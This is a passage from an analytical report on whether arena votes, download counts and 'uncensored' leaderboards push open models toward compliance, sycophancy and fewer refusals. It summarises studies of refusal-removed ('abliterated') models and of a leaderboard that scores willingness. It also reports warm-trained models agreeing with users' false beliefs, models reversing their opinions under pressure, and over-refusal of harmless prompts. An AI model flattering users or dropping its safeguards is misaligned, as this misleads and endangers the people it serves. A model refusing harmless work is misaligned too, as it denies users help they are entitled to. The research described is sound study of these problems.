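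Length had the strongest link. The characters wrote 62 words per message on average, compared with the users' 11, and some of the stronger models averaged over 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users want a storyteller who supplies detail and moves the plot along. They explain the surprising result for repetition by noting that the repeated parts were mostly descriptions of the scene, while the dialogue changed. Users tolerated inconsistencies in a character's biography, perhaps because they liked inventing new facts as they went, but they did care whether the character's behavior stayed consistent.

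The empathy result is the most relevant here, and its meaning depends on how the team measured it. An excerpt scored 1 if the user showed emotion and the character responded with empathy, -1 if the character didn't, and 0 if the user showed no emotion. But in roleplay, a user may display grief because the plot calls for it and may want the villain to gloat, which would score -1.

The study tested whether the characters were empathetic, not whether the model understood what the user wanted from the scene. A model could be highly attuned to its co-writer while playing a character with no sympathy for anyone. The importance of personality suggests that something like attunement to the user does bring people back, but the study didn't measure it.

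The data are also noisy. If two models were equally good, one would still beat the other on at least six days out of seven about 12% of the time, so a few of the 53 pairs could be flukes, which would make a weak effect of empathy hard to see. The results are also only correlations, and Zhang and colleagues examined each trait separately. Longer replies have more room for gestures, opinions and scenery, so length may explain part of the apparent appeal of these traits, as it does for headings on Arena.

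### Whether a model can be warm without being sycophantic

A model can be supportive and still disagree with the user, but whether it learns to do both depends on how its developer trains it to be warm.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested one common method of making models warmer on five models, four of them open-weight. The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They fine-tuned each model on these replies, then compared it with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

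The warm models made more mistakes on all four. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.) The increase was 11.9 points when the user also said they felt sad, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

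Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the damage. The warm models gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who checked only refusals and standard test scores could easily miss the damage.

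The experiment doesn't prove that warmth itself causes sycophancy, because the training data increased validating language along with expressions of empathy, inclusive words such as "we", and informal language. A model that has practised validating people will probably validate some false beliefs. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but say it is an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

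Their results also don't apply directly to roleplay. The researchers distinguish changing a model's general manner from having it play a character, and hobbyists usually create characters through written instructions. When the researchers used written instructions instead of training to make models warmer, the effect was smaller and less consistent. Accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in one open model and 12 in another when questions included false beliefs.

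The accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be warm matters little in fantasy roleplay, where users don't ask characters for medical advice. It does matter if users go on to talk to a character about their own lives, or if a developer trains warmth into a general model because it does well in roleplay. A ranking of roleplay models would reflect the benefit of warmth but not the lost accuracy, because it doesn't include questions with a right answer.

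### Companions and dependence

Some people use roleplay characters mainly as companions. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 such users and then followed 102 people for two weeks. Participants chatted daily with characters modelled on popular ones from Character.ai, a companion service, for the first week and then stopped for the second. They reported their mood with emojis three times a day while using the characters, and filled in a standard depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two. The characters ran on GPT-4.1, a closed model, so the results are only a rough guide to open ones.

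The interviews show why attunement appeals to people. One participant chose characters to match their "emotional vibe", and another valued a character "who will not judge me". A third felt relieved while chatting, but felt bad afterwards when they noticed that they would rather talk to the character than to people.

Mood tended to rise during each day's chats. Participants who began with high levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety had lower depression scores after the week of use. Scores also fell in a group of 10 people with milder distress but rose again once they stopped chatting, which Deng and colleagues describe as a rebound after temporary relief.

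That would be worrying if it held up, but it might not. Ten people is a very small group, and the paper's statistics for the rebound don't match. It gives a Z-score of 1.05 with a p-value of 0.040, but that score would normally give a p-value of about 0.29. There was also no comparison group without the characters, and people who feel unusually bad at the start of a study often feel better a week later whatever they do. Even a real rebound could mean either that the characters had made people dependent or that they had been helping.

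Participants were also told to chat every day, so the study can't show who would have kept returning unprompted, which is the behaviour that usage and retention rankings count. If a character helped someone feel well enough to call a friend instead, the ranking would count that person as a lost user. Such rankings can't distinguish attunement from dependence, because both add to the total.

Mentors and supportive friends lifted mood in every group, while romantic companions had less consistent effects. In the most distressed group, mood fell by 0.12 points on the emoji scale after romantic chats, though this could easily be chance. A ranking based on total roleplay traffic does not separate these uses.

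Deng and colleagues also ran all 17,305 exchanges through an automated moderation tool and checked the flagged ones by hand. The healthiest group had the highest share of flagged exchanges, at 24%, compared with 6% to 12% in the others. Most of the flagged content was violence and harassment, and the printed examples include a gleeful sword fight and a remark about "fat cats" in a conversation with a superhero. This supports the users' complaint that filters wrongly flag fiction as dangerous. But one participant in the most distressed group asked Walter White, the drug lord from *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and he chose death. The answer fits the character, but the model had no reliable way to tell whether the participant was asking only about him.

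The characters rarely refused violence, but they did turn down explicit sexual requests, usually without leaving the story. In one exchange, a user propositioned a brash cartoon character, who joked that he didn't do the X-rated show for free, "especially not in the lobby", and asked for a better pick-up line. He refused without breaking character or moralising, so a model can set limits without giving up the skills that roleplayers value. But the user's mood rating dropped from 5 to 3, and a more willing model would probably have won a side-by-side vote.

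## What do download counts and "uncensored" rankings reward?

Download counts mainly reward models that are small, established and easy to build into other software. There is little sign that refusing less gets a model more downloads. "Uncensored" rankings do reward low refusal, because their makers set out to measure it. That gives hobbyists a reason to publish copies of open-weight models altered to refuse rarely or never. Thousands of these copies exist, but the official releases still get far more downloads.

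### What Hugging Face counts

Hugging Face can record a "download" when nobody has downloaded the model. According to its *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, by default a small settings file that describes the model. It also counts requests for a file's details alone. A program that checks every morning whether a model has changed can therefore add about 30 downloads a month without fetching the model again.

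The public totals also don't show how many people made the requests. According to its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face provides the logs needed to work this out as a paid extra, and an organisation can get them only for its own models. The totals aren't final either. In a forum thread called *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users reported that some all-time counts had fallen overnight.

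In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models. They warn that bots, automated software tests and repeated fetches inflate download counts, especially for small models, which programmers use to check that their software works with a whole model family. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters received about 75% of the downloads in their data. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had 32.9 million downloads, as many as six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Mistral. Many people want a model that fits on a laptop, but their downloads can't be distinguished in the count from those made by test programs.

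Download counts can also understate how much a model is used. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers may add just one to the total.

Lambert and Brand argue that downloads still follow other measures of use closely enough to show broad trends. That seems right for their main finding, the rise of Chinese models, which also appears in OpenRouter's traffic. Downloads are less useful for comparing developers, since Qwen leads by a wide margin in downloads while DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter.

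Download counts also favor older models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's mid-year figures, reports that by August no model released in 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded. It also lists coding agents, AI programs that write and run software, as a growing source of traffic. Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of all models had fewer than 200 total downloads each, while the top 200 models received 49.6% of all downloads.

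Many hobbyists run compressed copies of a model because the full version won't fit on their computers. These copies usually sit in separate repositories, the pages where Hugging Face stores a model's files. Each repository has its own counts, so downloads and likes for a separate copy don't add to the original's totals.

Download counts can also include the same person more than once. Hugging Face counts every file downloaded in GGUF, a common format for home use, and one repository may hold the same model at a dozen levels of compression. Someone who downloads the whole repository then adds a dozen to the count, although Hugging Face believes most people download only one file.

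A model that programs fetch all day can have millions of downloads but few likes, because automated requests don't add likes. But likes favour famous launches. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b became the 43rd most-liked model in the site's history one day after its release in August 2025, according to AI World.

### A leaderboard for willingness

One person, known as DontPlanToEnd, runs the UGI Leaderboard. By mid-2026, about 1,800 accounts had liked it, and people had recently posted requests on Hugging Face to test both official releases and models altered to remove refusals.

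An early version of the UGI leaderboard had roughly 65 questions and tasks on five subjects that models often avoid: activities most people frown on, obscure internet knowledge, uncomfortable statistics, offensive stories and jokes, and political controversy. The UGI score was a model's average across the five. To score well, a model had to comply with the requests and get the answers right.

A second score, W/10, measured willingness more directly, by how far the maintainer could push a model before it refused, disobeyed its instructions or added an ethical disclaimer. In a reply to Hampetiudo, in *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10*, the maintainer explained that the score used a subset of the UGI questions. A model could do well on UGI and badly on W/10 if it answered accurately but followed each answer with a paragraph on why the question was immoral. W/10 penalized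 disclaimers more than Arena's voters did, who barely minded them as long as an answer was included.

The maintainer keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train on them, since doing so could raise a model's score without making it more knowledgeable or willing in general. But secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking whether the questions are fair.

The early UGI score also combined intelligence and lack of censorship, which users wanted to compare separately. Animus777, in *Intelligent vs Uncensored*, asked whether a high place meant that a model was smart or just uncensored. The maintainer acknowledged that the two were hard to separate because nearly every question tested both, so a model could lose the same points by refusing to answer or by lacking the knowledge. As a stopgap, the maintainer had added an intelligence score based on the questions where larger models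 did best, and described it as "kinda janky".

The willingness score was also imprecise. In a discussion called *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, a critic noticed that every W/10 score was a multiple of 10/11, and concluded that it rested on only 11 questions. The critic recommended the Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions. For a model that answers all n questions, the lower end of the 95% interval is:

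lower limit = n / (n + 1.96²) = 11 / (11 + 3.84) = 74%

A model that scores a perfect 10 might therefore answer only about three-quarters of all such questions. For a model that scores 9.1, the interval runs from 62% to 98%, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two.

The maintainer objected that there was no random sample to measure because the models gave nearly the same answers each time. But the critic was right that repeating the same questions doesn't remove the uncertainty, since a different set of 11 questions on the same subjects might have put the models in a different order.

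The maintainer planned to automate testing and drop multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by luck. DontPlanToEnd then stopped adding models while writing two to three times as many questions (*Model Testing Paused During Update Transition*). By April 2026, the leaderboard had a separate score for "natural intelligence". Doroshenko (2026) recorded OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 as its new leader in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

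In the early version of the ranking, the maintainer gave every model a standing instruction to answer whatever the user asked, however immoral, so the score favoured models that dropped their limits when told to. Later, the maintainer also proposed calculating the main score without that instruction. This would favour models that have few limits to begin with, and make it much harder for a developer to score well with a model that is cautious by default.

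### Refusing less as a way to win

One user on the leaderboard's discussion page urged others to publish a version of a large open model with its refusals removed. The original model had a UGI score of 54.56 even though it scored only 0.8 out of 10 for willingness. The user predicted that the altered version would score nearly 80 and take first place, and added that "lots of people are trying to get the top spot".

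The prediction was rough, as the user acknowledged. It relied on a correlation of 0.6 between willingness and UGI scores, so willingness accounts for about 36% of the variation in UGI (0.6 squared). A model that stops refusing also doesn't learn new facts, so it can only gain points for answers it already knew.

Another hobbyist's re-ranking of the same data gives willingness even more influence:

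combined score = (3 × UGI + 2 × intelligence + writing) × willingness

A model that scores 60 on each of the three measures in brackets and 5 for willingness gets a combined score of 1,800. A weaker model that scores 40 on each measure but 10 for willingness beats it with 2,400. Willingness also counts twice, because it already affects the UGI score. The formula will make sense to hobbyists who think a model on their own computer should obey them.

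The forum post and the re-ranking show that some hobbyists treat low refusal as a way to compete, and that the leaderboard gives them a score to aim for. Two examples aren't enough to tell how many people alter models to rank higher.

### How many refusal-removed models there are

The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories tied to the removal of safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 held original altered models, while 8,164 held compressed copies, an average of 2.4 for each original. The rest were 547 merged models and 178 datasets.

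Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, and some of their output is better evidence of demand than the rest. The largest takes requests from users, so at least some people wanted those copies. Another converts models of every kind in bulk, and models with refusals removed make up only 6% of its output.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, which hosted more than 700,000 language models at the time. Most model pages contain too little information to show whether a model has safeguards, so the researchers mapped how 17,104 models related to one another and to known training datasets. They labelled a small number by hand and used a neural network to infer the rest from those connections. They tested 84 of the models the network had classified as uncensored, and all 84 were.

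*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) gives a third figure, 8,608 repositories. Its search terms included "roleplay", so the total may include fiction models that still refuse some requests.

| Study | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Repositories tied to deliberate removal of safeguards, including copies and datasets | 12,360 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
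| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Language-model repositories with terms such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |

These totals can't show how fast the number is growing, because the studies counted different things. The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' count, with over 19 million downloads, was the original Mistral 7B base model. It wouldn't meet 10a Labs' definition, because it's an official release that had no safeguards to remove.

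This one model also distorts the average. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads, or about 179 million in total, and it accounts for more than a tenth of them. The 25 models with over a million downloads each make up 0.2% of the list but received at least 24% of the downloads. The typical uncensored model must have had far fewer than 15,461.

The 11,598 models are about 1.7% of the 700,000 on the site, a smaller share than one would expect if hobbyists saw low refusal as the best route to popularity. The true share could be higher, though, because the researchers mapped only a small part of the site. They also found that a third of the uncensored models had spread to other platforms, where Hugging Face doesn't count downloads.

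### Do downloads favour compliance?

Models altered to remove refusals do comply more often. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested a selection of models on unsafe requests, such as writing election disinformation or helping with crimes. The altered models complied with 74.1% of these requests on average, compared with 18.8% for unmodified ones. If people chose models mainly for compliance, the altered versions should overtake the official releases in downloads.

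Uncensored models get far fewer downloads than the models tracked by Lambert and Brand. In March 2025, the tracked models had 339 million downloads, or at least 226,000 each on average, which is about 15 times the average for Lin and colleagues' uncensored models. The gap is even wider for some individual models. One version of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, with refusals removed had about 23,000 downloads in a month, while the official version had 2 million soon after its release.

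These comparisons favour the official releases. Lambert and Brand chose their models for being prominent, and companies publicise new models widely. A popular model may also have dozens of refusal-removed versions that split the downloads between them. It would be fairer to compare refusal-removed models with other hobbyist versions of the same base model, at the same size and in the same format. In that comparison, the more compliant models might well get more downloads.

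The gpt-oss models are a useful test of whether refusals reduce downloads, because hobbyists criticised them for refusing too much. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* says the company trained them to refuse unsafe requests. Yet by the end of 2025, the two models had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models or all of Mistral's, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. By March 2026, their total had passed Mistral's.

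Lambert and Brand also compared each model's downloads with a target for its size, adjusted for time since release. They put gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super at roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target.

gpt-oss succeeded despite its reputation for refusing. That doesn't show that users liked the refusals, because the models were also capable and came from the best-known company in the field. Some of the downloads may have come from people who disliked the refusals and wanted to remove them, which requires downloading the official model first.

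Refusals also seem to be a minor topic on the models' own pages. For *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models, including both gpt-oss models. Only two threads concerned content moderation, while 85 were about getting permission to use a model. The sample also included image and video models, and people who dislike a model's refusals may complain elsewhere or switch to an altered version without commenting. But most people who posted had more basic problems, such as getting the model to run.

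Convenience seems to matter even to people who want an uncensored model. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended one, and a single family of models powered 30% of them. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's inclusion in a popular catalogue that lets programmers install a model with one command. The competing models were also uncensored, so low refusal rates alone can't explain the family's lead.

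### What else changes when refusals go

People who publish models with refusals removed often present the change as precise, leaving everything else alone. Standard tests partly support them. *What does abliteration actually cost* ("abliteration" is a hobbyist term for removing refusals) reports that one model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell only from 84.44% to 83.78%. But a knowledge test isn't designed to detect changes in disposition.

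In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, the independent researcher Fafuła (2026) looked for such changes in a task unrelated to refusal. Fafuła compared the official versions of Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B with refusal-removed versions that came from a single maker. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and had to bet on whether a share price would rise or fall over the coming week.

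Each model received the same analysts' reports on 60 Warsaw-listed companies in each of 18 weeks and made every decision five times, for 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all. No model refused the task, so any difference between the versions was a side effect.

| Change after refusals were removed | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
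| Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | -0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of that criticism | -0.95 | -2.17 |

Both altered models were more optimistic. Fafuła had predicted this before collecting the data, which makes it the study's most convincing result. Both also used fewer words such as "risk" and "doubt" when criticising their own decisions. But Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly, while Qwen's clearly rose.

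Fafuła checked whether the altered models had become worse at following instructions. Both versions of Qwen followed them equally well, so a decline in instruction-following can't explain the altered version's new optimism. The altered Gemma did slightly worse than the original. For example, it named a specific event that would change its mind in only 85% of its decisions, compared with 95% for the original.

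The study covers only two model families, one maker of altered versions and one unusual task. It also didn't include a version altered in an unrelated way, so it can't show whether the loss of refusals caused the optimism or whether any change of similar size would have too. Still, a hobbyist who picks a model for its willingness score could also get a more optimistic one, and neither that score nor a download count would reveal it.

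The altered Gemma's optimism could be mistaken for skill, because Warsaw's main share index rose by 15.4% over the period. In rising weeks, the altered model gained an average of 0.57% on the largest companies, while the original lost 0.04%. In falling weeks, it lost 0.61%, while the original gained 0.05%.

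## Have open models changed because of these rankings?

Open models have changed since the rankings appeared, but mostly not in the way voters would have pushed them. Newer Qwen and Mistral Small models refuse more harmful requests than their predecessors, and a comparison of about a hundred open and closed models found no rise in sycophancy since 2024. Llama models seem to refuse fewer harmless requests than they once did, but Meta attributes this to complaints from developers. The rankings may still have had an effect that other pressures are hiding.

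### What the evidence would have to show

The idea that rankings have made open models more compliant combines three claims. The first is that rankings reward compliance, and Arena's votes show that they do. The second is that open models have become more compliant, which can be shown only by running the same test in the same way on several generations of a model. The third is that the rankings caused the change, which requires some estimate of how the models would have behaved if their developers had ignored the rankings.

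Each of these claims needs separate evidence, because developers could ignore the votes and models could refuse less for other reasons.

### Refusals across generations

Some recent open models refuse harmful requests more often than earlier versions did, although Arena's voters mark down refusals even when the request is harmful. A developer who simply followed the votes would cut refusals of every kind. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that, on 972 harmful prompts, newer versions of Qwen and Mistral Small refused about 13 and 18 percentage points more often than their predecessors, while Gemma's rise of 1 point was within the margin of error. About two-thirds of Qwen's increase came from prompts that asked for harmful code.

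*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases from four model families and found smaller changes in the open ones. The newer version of Pixtral, Mistral's family for images and text, refused slightly less, and the newer Qwen refused slightly more. Refusals declined by a large amount in the closed families, GPT and Claude. The newer Pixtral was also a much bigger model, so the open pairs weren't close matches.

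Open models still refuse few requests on some dangerous subjects. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on biology requests that models should refuse, and the open-weight models ranked in the lower half. Among them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b correctly refused the most, at 47.1%, followed by gpt-oss-20b at 37.1% and GLM 5.2 at 33.4%. Three Mistral models, including the open-weight Mistral Large 3, refused only 9% to 10%. Such similar scores suggest a consistent policy, or consistent neglect, more than a gradual decline. Closed models of the GPT-4 generation also scored low, so part of the gap between open and closed models may exist because closed developers have since raised their standards.

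A model that refuses many harmless requests isn't necessarily good at refusing harmful ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (-0.03) between mistaken refusals and unsafe answers. The table gives some of their results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts chosen largely because they sound more dangerous than they are.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
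|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Model families also tended to behave similarly from one version to the next. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, mistaken refusals rose from 6.6% in Llama 2 7B to 8.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, and unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. Qwen's mistaken refusals stayed low from version 1.5 to 2.5, while its unsafe answers became slightly rarer. With so few generations per family, the differences between families weren't statistically significant.

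The increase for Llama conflicts with Meta's own description of Llama 3 as significantly less likely than Llama 2 to refuse by mistake (Meta, 2024). The choice of prompts may explain the disagreement. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and Llama 3 8B turned away a user who had only written about being proud to be Jewish. Training a model to recognise harmless uses of the word "kill" won't necessarily prevent refusals like these.

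Models from 2025 did much better on OR-Bench. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025), Llama 4 Scout and two sizes of Gemma 3 each refused about 0.3% of the English prompts, compared with 11% for Llama 3 8B, although Scout is a far larger model and the figures come from separate studies. The improvement was smaller in other languages, with Gemma 3 12B refusing 3.1% of the prompts in Spanish.

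So Llama probably makes fewer mistaken refusals than it used to, while Qwen made few to begin with. Gemma 3 also makes few, but these figures don't show whether earlier Gemma models made more. These studies give scores for DeepSeek and GLM at only one point in time, so they can't show a trend.

### Sycophancy over time

The broadest comparison over time comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba. In each message, the user described a decision and said which way they were leaning. An AI judge counted the points in each reply that supported that leaning and the points that opposed it.

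Every model gave more support than opposition. Since 2024, the supporting share has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.77). That p-value implies that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.8 points a year to a rise of about 1.3. For comparison, the study's deliberately sycophantic chatbot raised the share from 62% to 77%. The study could therefore have missed a slow drift, but not a large rise. The estimate pools open and closed models, so it could still hide an increase in the open ones alone.

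The first few models in the data were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. That earlier rise in sycophancy overlaps with Arena's first year, but also with the general spread of preference training, including training on data that companies collected privately.

Voters could still have influence even though the trend is flat. Participants in the study also rated the chatbots they had used, and found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 points less likely to want it again, though that result was borderline. If people like the current amount of agreement but don't want more, their votes would keep sycophancy at its current level.

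Models seem to have become better at resisting pressure. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 models in awkward conversations where a user pushed them to give way, and newer models held their position more often. How they did so depended on the developer. For example, some companies' models tended to name the user's feelings, while others gave a warning or offered an alternative. These differences would be surprising if all the developers were training towards the same set of votes.

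In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a more drastic form of sycophancy, in which a model reverses its own opinion. They asked 17 models 30 times per topic whether an everyday choice was good or bad, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. In a new conversation, the user expressed the opposite preference without an argument. Mistral's models switched sides in 40% of responses, Qwen's in 35% and Gemma's in 30%, compared with 12% for GPT and 11% for Gemini.

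The study's unfavorable result for open models is based on old, small ones. None had more than 27 billion parameters, and the Gemma models were all second-generation. The closed models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash. A fair comparison would match models by age and size.

Among the 12 models with an LMArena score, those with higher scores reversed themselves less. This counts against the simple theory that models climb the ranking by giving in to users. But Jiang and colleagues used the score as a measure of ability, and more capable models may hold firm for reasons unrelated to votes. Voters could still prefer whichever of two equally capable models gives in more easily. More capable models also do not always hold firm. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites early work in which larger models were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer.

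Different parts of training may have opposite effects on sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy, while greater scale and training for reasoning made models more resistant. If developers increased all three at once, scale and reasoning training could offset the effect of preference data, leaving sycophancy level.

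### What developers say they wanted

In its account of safety work on Llama 3, Meta said it changed Llama's refusals because developers had complained that Llama 2 sometimes rejected innocent prompts. For example, the company wanted the model to answer "How do I kill a computer program?" while still refusing to explain how to kill a neighbour. To reduce mistaken refusals, Meta trained Llama 3 on examples of such distinctions.

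Preferences mattered too, but Meta measured them itself. Its launch announcement for Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) describes a private set of 1,800 prompts on which human annotators compared the model with its rivals. The prompts included requests for advice, creative writing and playing a character. Meta kept the set from its own modelling teams to stop them tailoring the model to it. A company with a test like this can learn what people like without a public leaderboard.

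By 2025, the stated reason for reducing refusals had become political. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2% in Llama 4. Meta presented this as part of removing bias and compared the result with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In the same announcement, Meta advertised the arena score of an experimental version of Maverick, so it cared about the ranking, but it didn't connect the score to the drop in refusals.

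Other developers mention human preference more directly. In its release notes, the Qwen team credited Qwen3 with "superior human preference alignment" and listed creative writing and roleplay among the model's strengths. In the notes for a July 2025 update, the team promised "markedly better alignment with user preferences" on subjective tasks. The developer of GLM-4.6 advertised a style closer to human preferences and more natural roleplay. In these statements, neither developer says whose preferences it measured. They could mean arena votes, paid annotators, a reward model or their own users.

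Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) reports that Mistral Large 3 entered LMArena's leaderboard in second place among open models that don't use extended reasoning, and sixth among all open models. This shows that the company considered the rank good publicity, but a developer can advertise a rank without having trained for it.

MiniMax's roleplay models would face pressure to please users even without public leaderboards, because the company, like Chai, could learn what kept its users happy from their clicks. *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes MiniMax's three years of work on characters for its apps Talkie and Xingye. The developers found that users pressed "Regenerate" to get a different reply mostly at turning points in the story, such as a confession of love.

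### Rival explanations

Each possible cause should leave a different pattern of refusals, which gives a rough way to tell them apart.

| If the main cause were... | Refusals of harmless requests would... | Refusals of harmful requests would... |
|---|---|---|
| arena votes | fall | fall |
| complaints about needless refusals | fall | stay about the same |
| imitation of a closed model | move towards that model's | move towards that model's |
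| national rules on content | rise on restricted topics | depend on the law |
| low spending on safety | vary | stay low |
| a shift towards coding and agents | change little | change mainly for code |

User complaints are the explanation that best fits the changes in Llama. Meta reports that mistaken refusals fell, and Al Hasan and Biswas found in their tests that unsafe answers stayed rare from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. Heavy training on arena votes would probably have made unsafe answers more common, since it made one reward model prefer them. Still, complaints and votes overlap, because a user annoyed by a refusal can both vote against it and complain to Meta.

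Imitation is plausible because developers often train models on another model's answers, and the trained model tends to pick up the other's refusal habits. If GPT and Claude now refuse less, open models that learn from their answers may do the same. Arena votes could then influence open models indirectly, through closed models that had adapted to Arena. Imitation can also fail to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek made its 7-billion-parameter R1 by training a Qwen base model on answers from the full-size R1. The resulting model gave unsafe answers to almost 30% of harmful OR-Bench requests, compared with about 0.2% for Qwen's own assistant of the same size. The most likely reason is that the training concentrated on reasoning and included little practice at refusing, which could happen without any influence from leaderboards.

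National rules can raise refusal rates regardless of what leaderboard voters prefer. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 topics. DeepSeek refused at high rates on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Taiwan, while OpenAI's models did not. Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values", which is a more direct explanation for these refusals than leaderboard votes.

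The influence may extend beyond Chinese companies. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that models from five developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, were less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, left open whether the developers intended this.

Companies can also reduce refusals for political reasons. Gizmodo linked the changes in Llama 4 to Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to win favour with the Trump administration. That is a journalist's reading of his motives, but the timing gives it some support. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI announced a policy favouring "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, shortly after the change of president, and Llama 4 followed in April.

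Low spending on safety could explain the poor biology scores. That explanation would fit gpt-oss, which has relatively high refusal rates and comes from a company with a large safety staff. But refusal rates are an indirect guide to spending, because a company might spend a lot on safety and decide that biologists need answers, or spend little and copy a cautious model.

Developers have also shifted towards coding and agents. The blogger Simon Willison quotes an assessment that several recent open models from Chinese labs focus on such work. MiniMax calls its M2.1 a step towards "democratizing top-tier agentic capabilities". This shift may help explain why Qwen's refusals of requests for harmful code rose so much, since a developer that sells coding tools has reason to worry about malware. Rankings could also have encouraged the shift. Arena has a separate leaderboard for code, where GLM-5.1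 reached third place within days of its release.

### Popular models that refuse

A model can refuse requests and still be popular, so developers don't have to give up refusals to attract users. The gpt-oss models have strong downloads despite hobbyists' complaints, and they had the best biology refusals of any open model in *BioTIER*. Claude models, which are closed, had the highest refusal rates in both rounds of testing in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, yet Claude Opus 4.1 has tied for first place on Arena.

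These cases show that a capable model can refuse requests and still do well, but gpt-oss and Claude might have done even better without refusing. Mid-ranked open models would be a better test, because a small gain in votes could decide whether one gets noticed.

### How to isolate the effect of rankings

None of the comparisons above separates the effect of rankings from other causes. An experiment could isolate the effect of votes. Researchers would give several teams the same base model, computing budget and arena conversations, but show the votes to only a randomly chosen half of the teams. They would then test all the models for refusals, sycophancy and warmth. Any consistent difference between the two groups would be due to the votes. The RSI Arena study came close, but it had no control group because all its agents got the votes.

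The experiment would need many teams as well as many test prompts. Testing each model on about 1,900 harmless prompts gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 6% refusal rate and a 4% one. But two training runs can differ that much by chance, and using more prompts won't help determine whether the votes caused the difference.

Even a clear result would show only that votes can change models. To find out whether votes have changed the open models people use, researchers would need developers' records of private testing. For each release, they would run the same tests on every candidate the developer had entered in an arena, including the rejected ones. If developers were unintentionally selecting for compliance, the released models would refuse less on average than the rejected candidates. The researchers would also need the developers' internal test scores, to check whether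 the developers would have chosen the same models without the arena votes.

If the true shift is 0.46 standard deviations, as estimated earlier for ten candidates and a correlation of 0.3, researchers would need about 37 releases, each with its full set of candidates, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few developers release that many major models, so several competitors would have to share their records with the same researchers.

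## Can a leaderboard change what it rewards?

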